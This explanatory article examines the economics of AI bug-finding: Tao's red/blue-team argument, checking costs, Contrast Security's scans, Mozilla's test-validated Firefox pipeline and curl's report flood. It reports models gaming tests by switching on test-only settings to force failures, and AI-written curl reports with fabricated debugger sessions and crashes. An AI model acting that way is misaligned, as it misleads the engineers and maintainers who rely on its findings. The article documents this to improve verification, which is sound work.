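# Using capable but error-prone AI to find and fix mistakes in code and documents

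## Why a tool that is often wrong can still be useful

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can read, write and reason about prose and code. Programmers, researchers, charities and archivists now use these models to search whole codebases and document collections for mistakes. The models find errors that people had overlooked, but they also report errors that do not exist and miss many that do. A finding is a suspected mistake that a model has reported but nobody has yet checked. A person or program then has to check whether the finding is real. Checking often costs far more than running the model, and that cost largely determines whether the search was worthwhile.

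People ask LLMs to write essays or working programs more often than to find mistakes in them. A tool that is wrong one time in three is close to useless for writing a program, because each wrong line stays there and does damage until somebody notices it. The same tool can be good at finding mistakes, because a person or a test rejects its wrong findings before anyone changes the program.

### Tao's argument

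The mathematician Terence Tao described this asymmetry in a July 2025 post on Mathstodon, a social-media server for mathematicians. The grugq's newsletter (2025) carried the post's opening lines on 29 July. Tao took his terms from cybersecurity, where a "blue team" builds a secure system and a "red team" tries to break into it. He called the two tasks dual, a mathematical term for structures that mirror each other. The steps that follow appear in qsort's digest, *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*.

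Tao's first premise is that a blue team's output is only as strong as its weakest part. A good lock on the front door does little for a house with an open window. If a product has 20 parts that must all be right, and a builder gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole product will be right only 36% of the time. Mathematical proof is the purest example of this problem. In his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao gave it as a reason why mathematicians who write a proof together need so much trust in one another.

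Tao's second premise is that a red team's contributions add up. A report that lists a serious vulnerability (a software mistake that an attacker could use) and a trivial one is worth more than a report that lists only the serious one. A critic who is wrong many times and right once has still found one real flaw. Tao concluded that unreliable contributors may do more good on the red team, and he applied this to AI tools, saying it is better to have them criticise what human experts build than build in the experts' place.

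He set the condition that unreliable critics must supplement reliable ones, not replace them, because a team that drops its human reviewers will miss every mistake the machine overlooks. He also allowed an exception for blue teams, which can include unreliable builders if the red team is good enough to catch almost all of their errors.

In the online discussion *Tao on “blue team” vs. “red team” LLMs*, a commenter objected to the first premise, correctly pointing out that a security system is not always as weak as its weakest link. If two doors stand side by side, a burglar can choose the weaker one, but if he must go through both, he still has to get through the stronger one. Designers who put several barriers in a row can therefore tolerate a weak one. The premise applies only to products whose parts must all be sound, but these still include proofs, calculations and most computer code.

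The second premise has a gap that matters more here. It includes the value of a true criticism but not the burden of a false one. Contributions simply add up only if readers can dismiss the false ones with almost no effort. Tao did want experienced people to filter the output of unreliable ones, but the argument leaves out the work this takes.

Mathematicians used to be able to filter out bad human arguments quickly. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes a "smell test" in which an experienced reader forms an impression of an argument long before checking its steps. This works because people with poor mathematical intuition also tend to make superficial mistakes. That link doesn't hold for AI output, because developers train models to produce text that looks as much as possible like a correct proof. A page can appear flawless and still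 rest on a blunder such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime, so the reader has to check it line by line. The paper therefore weakens Tao's earlier argument. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had the same problem when they were swamped with fluent but invented vulnerability reports.

### Precision, recall and the price of a check

Suppose a charity publishes a 60-page report with ten mistakes, though nobody knows the number. A model reads the report and returns 20 findings. An editor then decides which are real, which matter and what to do first, which software teams call triage. Six findings are real mistakes, or confirmed errors, and the other 14 are false positives.

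Precision is the share of findings that are confirmed errors, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. Recall is the share of all the mistakes present that the tool found, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The editor knows the precision as soon as triage ends, but she cannot know the recall because she doesn't know that the tool missed four mistakes. Measuring recall requires a text with a known number of mistakes, for instance one in which somebody planted them.

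If each check takes ten minutes, the editor spends 200 minutes and pays about 33 minutes of her time per confirmed error. To put this generally, let *N* be the number of findings, *p* the precision, *c* the cost of checking one finding, *V* the value of one confirmed error and *s* the cost of the scan. The search yields *pN* confirmed errors worth *V* each. Checking everything costs *Nc*, and the scan costs *s* on top. The net value is therefore

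*N*(*pV* − *c*) − *s*.

Tao's argument is the special case in which checking takes no effort, so *c* is zero. Every finding then has an expected value of *pV*, which is positive at any precision above zero, so a longer list is always better. When checking takes effort, a finding is worth having only if *pV* exceeds *c*, and each extra finding with *pV* below *c* adds to the loss.

Ignoring *s*, the search breaks even when *p* = *c*/*V*. If a check costs $10 and correcting a mistake is worth $1,000, the search breaks even at a precision of 1%, or 99 false positives for every real error. If the mistake is a misplaced comma and correcting it is worth only $5, *c*/*V* is 2. Precision cannot exceed 1, so no model could be accurate enough to justify paying a person to check for mistakes like this.

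Dividing total spending, *s* + *Nc*, by the *pN* confirmed errors gives the cost of each one:

(*s*/*N* + *c*)/*p*.

Halving the precision doubles the cost.

The formula also includes recall implicitly. If the text contains *M* mistakes and the recall is *r*, then *pN* equals *rM*. Recall determines how many of those mistakes the tool finds, while precision determines how much checking each one takes to confirm. Precision depends on the text as well as the tool. Suppose the same model checks a cleaner report with five mistakes, and still has 60% recall and 14 false positives. Only three of its 17 findings are real errors, so precision drops to 18% and each confirmed error takes 57 minutes of checking instead of 33. The same tool can therefore look excellent on neglected material and poor on material that careful people have already reviewed.

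The model is crude in two ways. It treats all mistakes as equally valuable, but a sensible checker starts with the findings that would matter most and stops when the rest aren't worth the effort. It also assumes that the checker always judges findings correctly, but reviewers who trust the tool too much will misjudge some of them.

### The $315 scan

An AI scan that cost $315 left $128,000 of work behind it, according to *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, a blog post by the security company Contrast Security. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, quoted the company in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* on 6 October 2026 (Stenberg, 2026).

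Contrast Security ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 over a business application of 1.8 million lines, using a deliberately basic set-up that an analyst might build as a side project. In seven hours, the scan produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high-severity. The company assumed that a security engineer costs $150,000 a year, or about $72 an hour, and spends 30 minutes checking each finding. That makes *c*, the cost of checking one finding, $36. Checking all 3,560 would cost about $128,000 and take close to a full year of one engineer's time. The scan itself adds nine cents per finding.

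One of the false positives shows why the half hour of checking is needed. The scanner reported a critical SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through a form or a web address. The suspicious line did build a database query by inserting text into it, which is how such flaws usually arise. But the text was a constant written into the code, so no outsider could change it. An engineer had to open the file and trace where the value came from to see that.

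The $128,000 total could be too high or too low. It is based on checking all 3,560 findings, but Contrast Security concedes that many are not worth the trouble, and checking only the 1,000 high-severity ones would cost $36,000. On the other hand, 30 minutes per finding could be too little. Stenberg's slides give hours to days for each vulnerability report that curl receives, and at four hours per finding the total would exceed $1 million.

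The cost of checking findings also has to be weighed against the value of the real ones. At $36 a check, if a confirmed vulnerability is worth $1,000, checking breaks even when 3.6% of findings are real (a precision of 3.6%). If it is worth $50,000, three real vulnerabilities among the 3,560 findings would cover the cost of checking them all. Contrast Security doesn't say how many were real, only that it judged the vast majority to be noise. Some of that noise was to be expected, because the target had already been through years of automated scanning, bug bounties and annual penetration tests. These must have left few easy mistakes to find, and precision falls when mistakes are rare.

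The company also tried specialised agents, each looking for one class of vulnerability. It stopped before covering the whole application, and estimated from the partial results that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 including triage. The agents produced fewer but better findings, so spending shifted from *c* to *s* and the total hardly changed.

The tools did better on a smaller application of 50,000 lines. Contrast Security used it to compare the basic scan, the specialised agents and Claude Security, a commercial Anthropic scanner that runs on the larger Claude Opus 4.7 model.

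| Scanner | Findings | Cost of scan | Scan cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scan | 36 | $3 | $0.08 |
| Specialised agents | 8 | $50 | $6.25 |
| Claude Security | 19 | $236 | $12.42 |

The two clearest real vulnerabilities were both failures to check whether a user was allowed to do something. The agents and Claude Security each found both. The basic scan found neither, and would have used about $1,300 of labour. Even if nothing else on the agents' list was real, eight checks at $36 each plus the $50 scan would cost $338, or $169 per confirmed error. That is very little to pay for finding a hole in an application's access control.

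Contrast Security has an interest in the gloomier reading, because it sells security software that watches applications while they run, and its post ends by recommending that kind of software. On a marketing page, it uses the same tests to estimate $6.4 million of triage labour across 50 codebases. The post's counts are also inconsistent. It reports 59 distinct findings on the small application, three of them common to all three scanners, but the scanners' lists total only 63 entries. That leaves room for four repeats, and three findings on all three lists would produce six.

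### What it takes to settle a finding

The blog essay *Automation and Validation* argues that output which is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if there is a way to identify the other 10%. The cost of doing this varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the method. The amount of work required for different kinds of findings varies far more than model fees and hourly wages do.

Running a test is the easiest way to check a reported bug. If a model claims that a certain input crashes a program, a script can run the program on that input and detect whether it crashes. This takes seconds and no human judgement, so the model may be useful even if well under 1% of its claims are correct. A crash proves that the bug exists, but a passing test doesn't rule it out, because it may have been the wrong test. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq provide a similar check.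 They accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so they reject any invalid proofs an AI writes.

When a finding concerns a total, a percentage or a unit conversion, someone can check it by redoing the calculation, often in a spreadsheet. Some results take much less work to check than to produce. For example, substituting a solution back into an equation is much easier than solving the equation. *Automation and Validation* also describes consistency checks, such as confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. A failed consistency check shows that there is an error but not where it is, and errors can remain even when the check passes.

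Looking up a source takes a person minutes. To check an AI-generated claim that a report misquotes a study, someone has to get the study, find the passage and compare it with the quotation. A careful reader can usually do this without special training, unless the dispute is about whether a paraphrase is fair.

Asking an expert is the most time-consuming way to check a finding. It is necessary when the finding is that an analysis ignored a relevant factor or relied on weak evidence, because no test, calculation or document can settle that. According to Phillips, researchers at the charity evaluator GiveWell spent about 75 minutes reviewing AI output for each programme they examined.

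Automated tests are usually the cheapest way to check a finding, followed by lookups and then expert review, but there are exceptions. Building a test for a flaw that appears only on unusual hardware can take longer than talking to a specialist. Still, the differences in checking costs are large enough to determine whether the same tool is worth using. If each mistake found is worth $500 and an automated test costs ten cents a run, the search breaks even at a precision of 0.02%. If each finding requires a ten-dollar lookup, the break-even precision is 2%. If each takes 75 minutes of an expert's time at $72 an hour, it is 18%.

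### Checking as the scarce resource

Three economists have built a theory of the whole economy on this cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the limit on growth becomes the human capacity to verify it. They write the cost of verifying a task as

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *S* is the checker's stock of experience, *w* is the wage that such experience commands, and *t* is the time it takes for the truth to come out. For a compiler error *t* is milliseconds. For a venture-capital investment it is years, and the cost is high even if the reading takes an afternoon, because the person who approved the investment answers for it throughout. Experience helps an expert to see sooner whether something will fail. But if wages rise faster than experience does, the best checkers cost more per task even though they work faster.

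In their model, a task is worth verifying when this cost is below a budget *B*, the most anyone would pay for the assurance. For a finding, that budget is *pV*, so their condition is the same as the break-even rule above. The economists also predict that checking everything will become impossible, because computing power can multiply the output to be checked, while experts take years to train and automation removes the junior work on which they used to learn. Organisations will then fall back on samples, automated tests and triage. Tao expects something similar in his own field. An OpenAI article on his work lists checking the result among the skills that become scarce as routine problem-solving gets cheaper.

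Catalini and colleagues worry most about firms that put unverified AI work into use because checking it costs too much. The problem is milder when the AI is looking for errors, because an unchecked finding changes nothing by itself. The loss is the harm a real error does while the finding waits to be checked, which is serious mainly in security, where an attacker with the same tool may find the flaw first.

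Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI output creates false confidence, because a checker that shares the producer's blind spots will approve the producer's mistakes. In a small trial by Contrast Security, Claude judged 523 findings it had generated. It confirmed 1.1% and left 73% for further analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9% and left 57% open. Security engineers then reviewed the findings that came through the panel's vote and judged half of them false.

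That fits the warning, though shared blind spots may not be the cause. Many of the false positives looked dangerous in the code but were harmless in the running application, which none of the models had access to. A list that is half right is a large improvement for the engineer who has to read it. At $36 a check, each confirmed error costs her employer $72, before the models' fees. The drawback is that an unknown number of real vulnerabilities may remain in the 57% left open.

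A better objection to the economists' claim is that verification can itself quickly come to require much less work. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that rewriting an ordinary proof in a form that a proof assistant can check took five to ten times as long as writing the proof, too long to do routinely. Three months later, Tao reported that in recent weeks AI had finished within hours almost every task he set in a project to move laborious estimates from number theory into Lean, a proof assistant (*When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, 2026). Shortly before, volunteers who knew both the mathematics and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish one such task.

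Catalini and colleagues name mathematical proof as an exception, a field where checking is easy by nature, and the scarcity they describe applies to work without such a test. But the exception is wide, and it grows whenever someone turns a judgement into a test that a machine can run. People still have to decide whether the machine ran the right test. A proof assistant confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which can be worth little if the assumptions are unrealistic. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software with a formal proof of correctness that held for two aircraft flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

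## Firefox: findings confirmed by a failing test

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox web browser, uses automatic tests to decide whether a suspected vulnerability is real. When a model suspects one, it has to write a small test that makes the browser fail, and engineers see the finding only if the test works. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Models working under this rule found about four-fifths of the 423.

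Mozilla's staff and outside researchers have tested Firefox for more than two decades, so it should have few easy mistakes left. Precision is usually lower on code like that, but Mozilla's engineers report fewer than 15 false positives in total.

### Fuzzing and memory errors

Much of Firefox is in C++, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. The program reserves a block of memory before using it and releases the block afterwards. If it keeps using a block it has released, or reads past the end of one, it is working with data that belongs to something else. An attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program. Rust, a newer language, prevents the most common errors of this kind, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says the organization cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++.

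Fuzzing has for years been the main automated way to find such errors. A program feeds the browser huge numbers of unexpected inputs and records which ones make it crash. This requires no understanding of the code. Fuzzing works well when random changes to a web page soon reach the faulty line, but poorly when the fault appears only if several distant parts of the browser are in an unusual state at once.

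A memory error doesn't always crash the browser, which may keep running with the wrong data and show no sign of trouble. Developers therefore test with AddressSanitizer, a tool that builds a version of the program with extra memory checks. When the program accesses memory it shouldn't, this version stops and reports where the error happened. Developers can tell whether a test triggered such an error by checking for a report, without having to interpret the result.

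Expert researchers read the source code and reason about it to find flaws that fuzzing misses, but they are few and the work is slow. LLMs can do the same, but Mozilla at first found that their reasoning was wrong too often.

### From reading code to running it

Mozilla's engineers first asked models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find vulnerabilities by reading high-risk code, without letting them run anything. According to Mozilla's May 2026 account, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the results showed some promise but included too many false positives for large-scale use. Contrast Security's scanner also produced a false positive when it mistook a constant for an attacker's input.

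In early 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies its models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, sent Mozilla more than a dozen vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. Each report included a minimal test case, a small input that reproduced the failure. Engineers could verify the reports quickly and began adding fixes within hours, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*.

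After Mozilla asked for more, the search grew to nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla classed 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and the other 90 as ordinary bugs. Some of the 90 were assertion failures. An assertion is a line of code where the programmer states what must be true at that point, and a test version of the program stops if it isn't.

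By Mozilla's count, all 112 reports described real bugs, but only one in five described a bug an attacker might use. Precision was therefore close to 100% for a team that wanted to fix any bug, but 20% for a team that wanted only vulnerabilities. A failing test shows that the program misbehaves, but Mozilla's engineers still had to decide whether the misbehaviour mattered.

The test cases also moved most of the work of weeding out false positives from Mozilla to Anthropic, which tried to validate each bug before submitting it. Mozilla told the team which kinds of test case were worth sending, but it still had a great many real bugs to handle. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, said that the organisation mobilised as it would for a security incident to triage more than 100 bugs and fix most of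 them.

### The pipeline

After fixing that first batch, Mozilla built its own harness, the software that gives a model tools, assigns its tasks and tests its output. The engineers built it on their fuzzing system, which could already run the browser on many machines and detect failures.

The engineers began by using Claude Opus 4.6 to look only for sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website in its own process, called a sandbox, which has few privileges. A separate parent process has wider access to the computer. A sandbox escape is a flaw that lets hostile code cross from the sandbox into the parent process. Fuzzing rarely finds such flaws. At first the engineers watched each run in a terminal and adjusted the instructions. Once the results were good, they ran many searches in parallel.

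Each search starts with a target, usually one file or function. Engineers choose targets partly by judgement and partly from automated signals. The harness then tells the model that the target contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case.

That instruction may well be untrue, since nobody knows whether the file contains a bug. It would be a bad prompt for a read-only audit, because a model that has to name a bug can always invent a plausible one. Here an invented bug only wastes computing time, because the test fails to reproduce it.

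The model works on a temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of the Firefox code. It forms a hypothesis, writes a test, runs it and uses the result to revise the hypothesis. Grinstead said in an interview for Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that, for memory errors, the harness prompts the model to keep working unless the test triggers AddressSanitizer.

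A sandbox escape matters only after an attacker has taken over the sandboxed process, so the test has to simulate that takeover. The model may do this by rewriting Firefox's code, provided that the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. The test succeeds if the unaltered parent process then fails. Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for vulnerabilities, has similar rules.

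An agent that runs code can damage or leak anything its machine can reach, so it needs a machine that holds nothing valuable and cannot pass changes to other systems. Mozilla's virtual machines cannot publish the changes the model makes. When a search ends, the harness writes any findings to an internal database and destroys the machine.

The pipeline then compares the findings with one another and with known issues, because separate searches can find the same flaw. Engineers rate the severity of each remaining finding, write a patch (a code change that corrects the flaw), review and test the patch, and schedule it for a release. Mozilla normally keeps the detailed report private for several months after the fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

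Other projects could reuse much of the harness, but Mozilla found that the rest of the pipeline had to suit its code, tools and procedures. Its engineers refined the pipeline with constant feedback from the colleagues who received the bug reports.

### Where the test falls short

Grinstead traced most of the remaining false positives to tests in which the model had changed a precondition, for example by switching on a setting that exists only for testing or calling a private function that no website can reach. The browser did fail, but in a state that no attacker could bring about. The proof about collision-avoidance software had the same weakness. Each time the engineers found such a false positive, they changed the harness to prevent similar ones.

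Mozilla credited one model with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in a single release, so 15 false positives would mean a precision of about 95%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the pipeline also found vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in other releases. Contrast Security's panel of models, which could not run the application, reached only about 50%. However, Mozilla counted the false positives itself, and the count includes only findings that somebody recognised as false. Mozilla doesn't report how many hypotheses the models tested and dropped, or how much the computing cost.

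The method requires a clear condition for success. Memory errors are the easiest case because one rule applies to the whole program: it must never access memory it isn't allowed to use. Many other vulnerabilities break a rule specific to one feature, and a machine can test for these only if somebody has stated the rule.

One of the reports Mozilla published describes a bug in which the privileged parent process would decode an image supplied by a sandboxed process. Decoding an image is normal behaviour and needn't cause any failure. The mistake was trusting the image's source, which would be dangerous only if the decoder also had a flaw. Mozilla noted that finding this mistake required reasoning about trust that is difficult to automate.

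Some problems are design choices that people later reconsider. Until Firefox 153, extensions could read local files without asking the user for that specific permission. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) list the new permission among the quarter's security improvements in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. AddressSanitizer could not have flagged the old behaviour, because the browser was working as designed. The access-control flaws in Contrast Security's trial also don't corrupt memory, so a test for them has to specify who may do what.

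The absence of a finding is also weak evidence that code is sound, since the model may have missed the flaw, but logs of failed attempts can be useful. In recent years, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox through prototype pollution, or tampering with the shared templates that JavaScript objects inherit from. Mozilla responded by locking those templates in the parent process by default. The harness logs showed that the models tried this approach many times and the lock stopped them. The engineers wrote that seeing this was more rewarding than finding more bugs.

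### What the 423 fixes include

Mozilla released Firefox 150 on 21 April 2026 and credited 271 of its fixes to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not available to the public. One 15-year-old flaw was in the code that displays captions for groups of form fields, and a 20-year-old flaw was in the code that transforms XML documents. Mozilla broke down the month's 423 fixes by how the flaws were found, but it divided 111 of them only "roughly" into thirds, so three of the numbers below are approximate.

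| How the flaw came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The last two rows add up to about 78, roughly three times the total for a normal month in 2025, so April would have been exceptional even without the pipeline. Mozilla had noticed a sharp rise in outside reports over the preceding months. Monthly fixes had also started rising before April. Mozilla's chart shows 60 to 70 a month in February and March, although The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* gives 76 for March.

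Readers who looked for the 271 fixes in Mozilla's public security advisories found different numbers. Software companies identify vulnerabilities by CVE numbers, which are entries in a shared public catalogue. Mozilla used to group the flaws its own staff had found under a few collective entries, and Firefox 150 had three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total is 316 rather than 271 because it also includes flaws that Mozilla found with other models, fuzzing and manual inspection.

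Braun and Kerschbaumer report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory vulnerability it finds internally, in anticipation of a possible change to the CVE rules. The number of Firefox CVEs will therefore jump even if the number of flaws stays the same. CVE counts are also unreliable for comparing browsers, because companies do not have to assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities they discover themselves.

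Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger a high-rated flaw. A moderate flaw would be rated high except that the victim would have to do something unusual and complicated to trigger it. Low-rated flaws, such as a crash that exposes nothing, are far from harming anyone. Mozilla reserves a fourth rating, critical, for flaws that would otherwise be rated high but are already public or that attackers are known to be using.

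A flaw can have a high rating even if nobody has a working attack that uses it. Attackers usually have to combine several flaws, because taking over the process that displays a web page still leaves them inside the sandbox, and the operating system has its own protections.

Mozilla also doesn't normally try to build an attack to see whether a flaw is exploitable. If AddressSanitizer reports one of the familiar kinds of memory error, the engineers assume that somebody could exploit it with enough effort, and they rate its severity as high. This avoids the risk of wrongly dismissing a dangerous flaw and saves the time experts would spend on the analysis, but it means that engineers treat some flaws as urgent that no attacker could have used.

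Because the test made bugs easy to confirm, Mozilla had a lot of repair work to do. More than 100 people contributed code, and others triaged findings, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla describes long days over several months. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, has heard from executives at large technology companies who expect to reassign thousands of engineers to similar work for months. Holley also warned that many open-source projects lack the access or the staff to do the same.

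### How much was the model and how much the harness

Mozilla credits its success to more capable models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. Both improved within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. The failed audits with GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 differed from the later work in both respects, so it's unclear from them whether the old models would have done well with a harness, or a new model without one.

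The Next Web's comparison of the 22 vulnerabilities from the Opus 4.6 scan with the 271 from Mythos Preview, a twelvefold increase, probably overstates the difference between the models. The 22 came from the collaboration with Anthropic, before Mozilla had its full pipeline, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) says that its staff later found dozens more. However, Mythos Preview had the harder task, because engineers had already fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found.

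The April breakdown is a fairer comparison because all the models worked in the same pipeline. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 fixes and the other models for about 37. But Mozilla doesn't say how many searches each model ran, and it may have used Mythos Preview far more. Mozilla's engineers did observe that changing to a better model improved every stage. The new model was better at finding possible bugs, building tests to demonstrate them, and explaining their causes and effects.

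The harness seems to explain why so few false positives reached the engineers, since a test rejects an imaginary memory error whichever model proposed it. The model seems to largely determine how many real errors pass the test and how obscure they are. If so, a weak model in a good harness would report few errors but also few false positives. Running an old model in the new harness, and Mythos Preview without the ability to run code, would test this directly, but Mozilla's account describes neither experiment.

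The order of work matters for a software team. Mozilla first built its pipeline with models that anyone could buy, and found serious vulnerabilities with them. Switching to Mythos Preview was trivial once Mozilla gained access. It advises other developers to start the same way, with a simple prompt and a current model, and to improve the system as they watch it work.

### Since May 2026

The pace of fixes has stayed high. Mozilla's engineers have been using Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models since February, and have released more than seven times as many security fixes in that time as in the same part of 2025. Holley gave this figure in a late-October post, as reported by Antipov (2026) in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. Mozilla released 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025, so seven times as many would be 140 to 210 a month. April's 423 was well above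 that average, as one would expect if the first searches cleared part of a backlog.

Firefox still had many flaws after the earlier searches. Holley had told *Wired* in the spring that, as far as Mozilla could tell, automated techniques could now cover the full range of bugs that lead to vulnerabilities. OpenAI has since said that its GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla rated high severity. OpenAI supplied repeatable tests and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. Some of these flaws may be in code written after April. The earlier searches missed the rest, even though the models could in principle detect that kind of error.

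Mozilla released Firefox 159 on 27 October with 167 security fixes. The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits all of them to OpenAI's tools, but the article says only that dozens came from those tools. It is unclear how many of those dozens are among the 81.

By late October, Antipov reports, Mozilla was also checking new code changes for mistakes. In May it had been searching existing files and planned to add these searches to its continuous integration system, which builds and tests Firefox whenever a developer submits a change. Its engineers expected models to do at least as well with a single change as with a whole file. Mozilla has not published how many mistakes it catches in new changes or how often the findings are false. Checking at this stage should make repairs easier, because the programmer who made the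 mistake still remembers the code.

Mozilla's *Engineering Effectiveness Newsletter (Q2 2026 Edition)* (2026) describes a related agent, then in testing, that starts work when a change stops Firefox from building and can email developers an analysis and a proposed patch. The patch can also be checked automatically, by trying to build Firefox with it applied.

Faster discovery has made the period after a fix more dangerous. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can see a patch before most users have installed it and work backwards to the flaw. This used to take considerable skill, but models now make it easier. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, asked the model GLM 5.3 to build attacks from the information available when Mozilla released particular versions of Firefox. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs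 en même temps* that they compromised six versions in the laboratory by combining several flaws, one of them previously unknown. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.

Test cases add to this danger. After fixing a bug, developers normally keep a regression test, which checks that the bug hasn't come back. The test can reveal what triggers the bug, so it can help attackers as much as engineers. Mozilla now keeps these tests private until the fix reaches users.

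Mozilla has also halved the length of its release cycle and moved to weekly updates. Holley's post further proposes releasing fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times. An attacker who needs one flaw to get into the sandbox and another to get out would then learn about only one of them from recent patches. Mozilla has not said when it will start staggering fixes, and it doesn't want the new schedule to delay repairs. Browsers still need several days of testing before each release, and some users install updates late.

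## curl and other volunteer projects: who pays for checking

Mozilla runs its own searches and employs the engineers who check the findings, so each false positive its harness filters out saves its engineers time. Most open-source projects lack this control, because their code is public and anyone can run a model over it and send in the results. The people who maintain each project, often volunteers, then have to work out which findings are right.

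The curl project has described this in unusual detail. Thousands of other programs use its library, libcurl, to transfer data. The project's maintainers were struggling with reports of invented vulnerabilities in 2025, and with accurate reports by the spring of 2026.

### A report in which nothing was real

curl used to run a bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform where companies and projects receive security reports. During 2025, people sent it large numbers of reports that a model had written and that they had apparently not checked.

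Stenberg analyzes one of these reports in his slides. It described a flaw in a particular function and included, as evidence, a session from gdb, a debugger that programmers use to run software step by step and inspect it when it crashes. The session showed a crash and the contents of the processor's registers, the small storage slots that hold the data it is working on.

The function didn't exist and the crash didn't happen. The debugger session and the register contents were inventions too.

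Careful researchers send debugger sessions because they normally show that somebody ran the program and saw it fail, but a model had made this one up. A maintainer can search the code and learn within a minute that a function doesn't exist. If the model had picked a real function, she would have had to build curl and try to reproduce the crash, and if she failed, she would still have wondered whether she had used the wrong version or settings. Mozilla avoids this problem because its harness runs the test itself, so nobody has to trust a written account.

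In January 2026, curl received seven AI-generated reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Stenberg describes the burnout of answering "This isn't real" many times a day. On 1 February, the project ended its bounty and left HackerOne. He hoped people would have no reason to send junk if curl stopped paying for reports, and expected the best researchers to keep reporting anyway, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. GitHub and email proved to be poor channels for security reports, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

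### Accurate reports, in greater numbers

After that, the invented reports almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept growing. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports in April were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate in earlier years. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI reports became common.

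In May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). If each report took four hours, towards the low end of Stenberg's range, one a day would take 28 hours a week, or 70% of a full-time job, not counting repairs.

Many of the reports that were not confirmed as vulnerabilities still described real bugs. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an average of about 43% of reports in 2026, up to early November, described ordinary bugs. If the April confirmation rate held, nearly 60% of reports identified a real mistake.

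The number of confirmed vulnerabilities exceeded Stenberg's forecasts. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 in 2026. By 12 June he expected more than 70, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, adds that the first half of the year would bring more than 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. By November the team had confirmed 81.

### 45 findings in one email

In late October 2026, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source software on Anthropic's own machines. On 5 November, an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and the other 44 low. Each came with a report and a reproducer (a small test that triggers the problem), and many came with a suggested patch. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team left for later.

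Stenberg entered the 45 findings in curl's issue tracker over several days to spread the work. The maintainers then gave a first verdict on each.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The fix suggested in the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code in curl with code that had the very vulnerability the finding described. An unchecked finding is normally harmless, but a maintainer who applied this fix without checking it would have made curl less secure.

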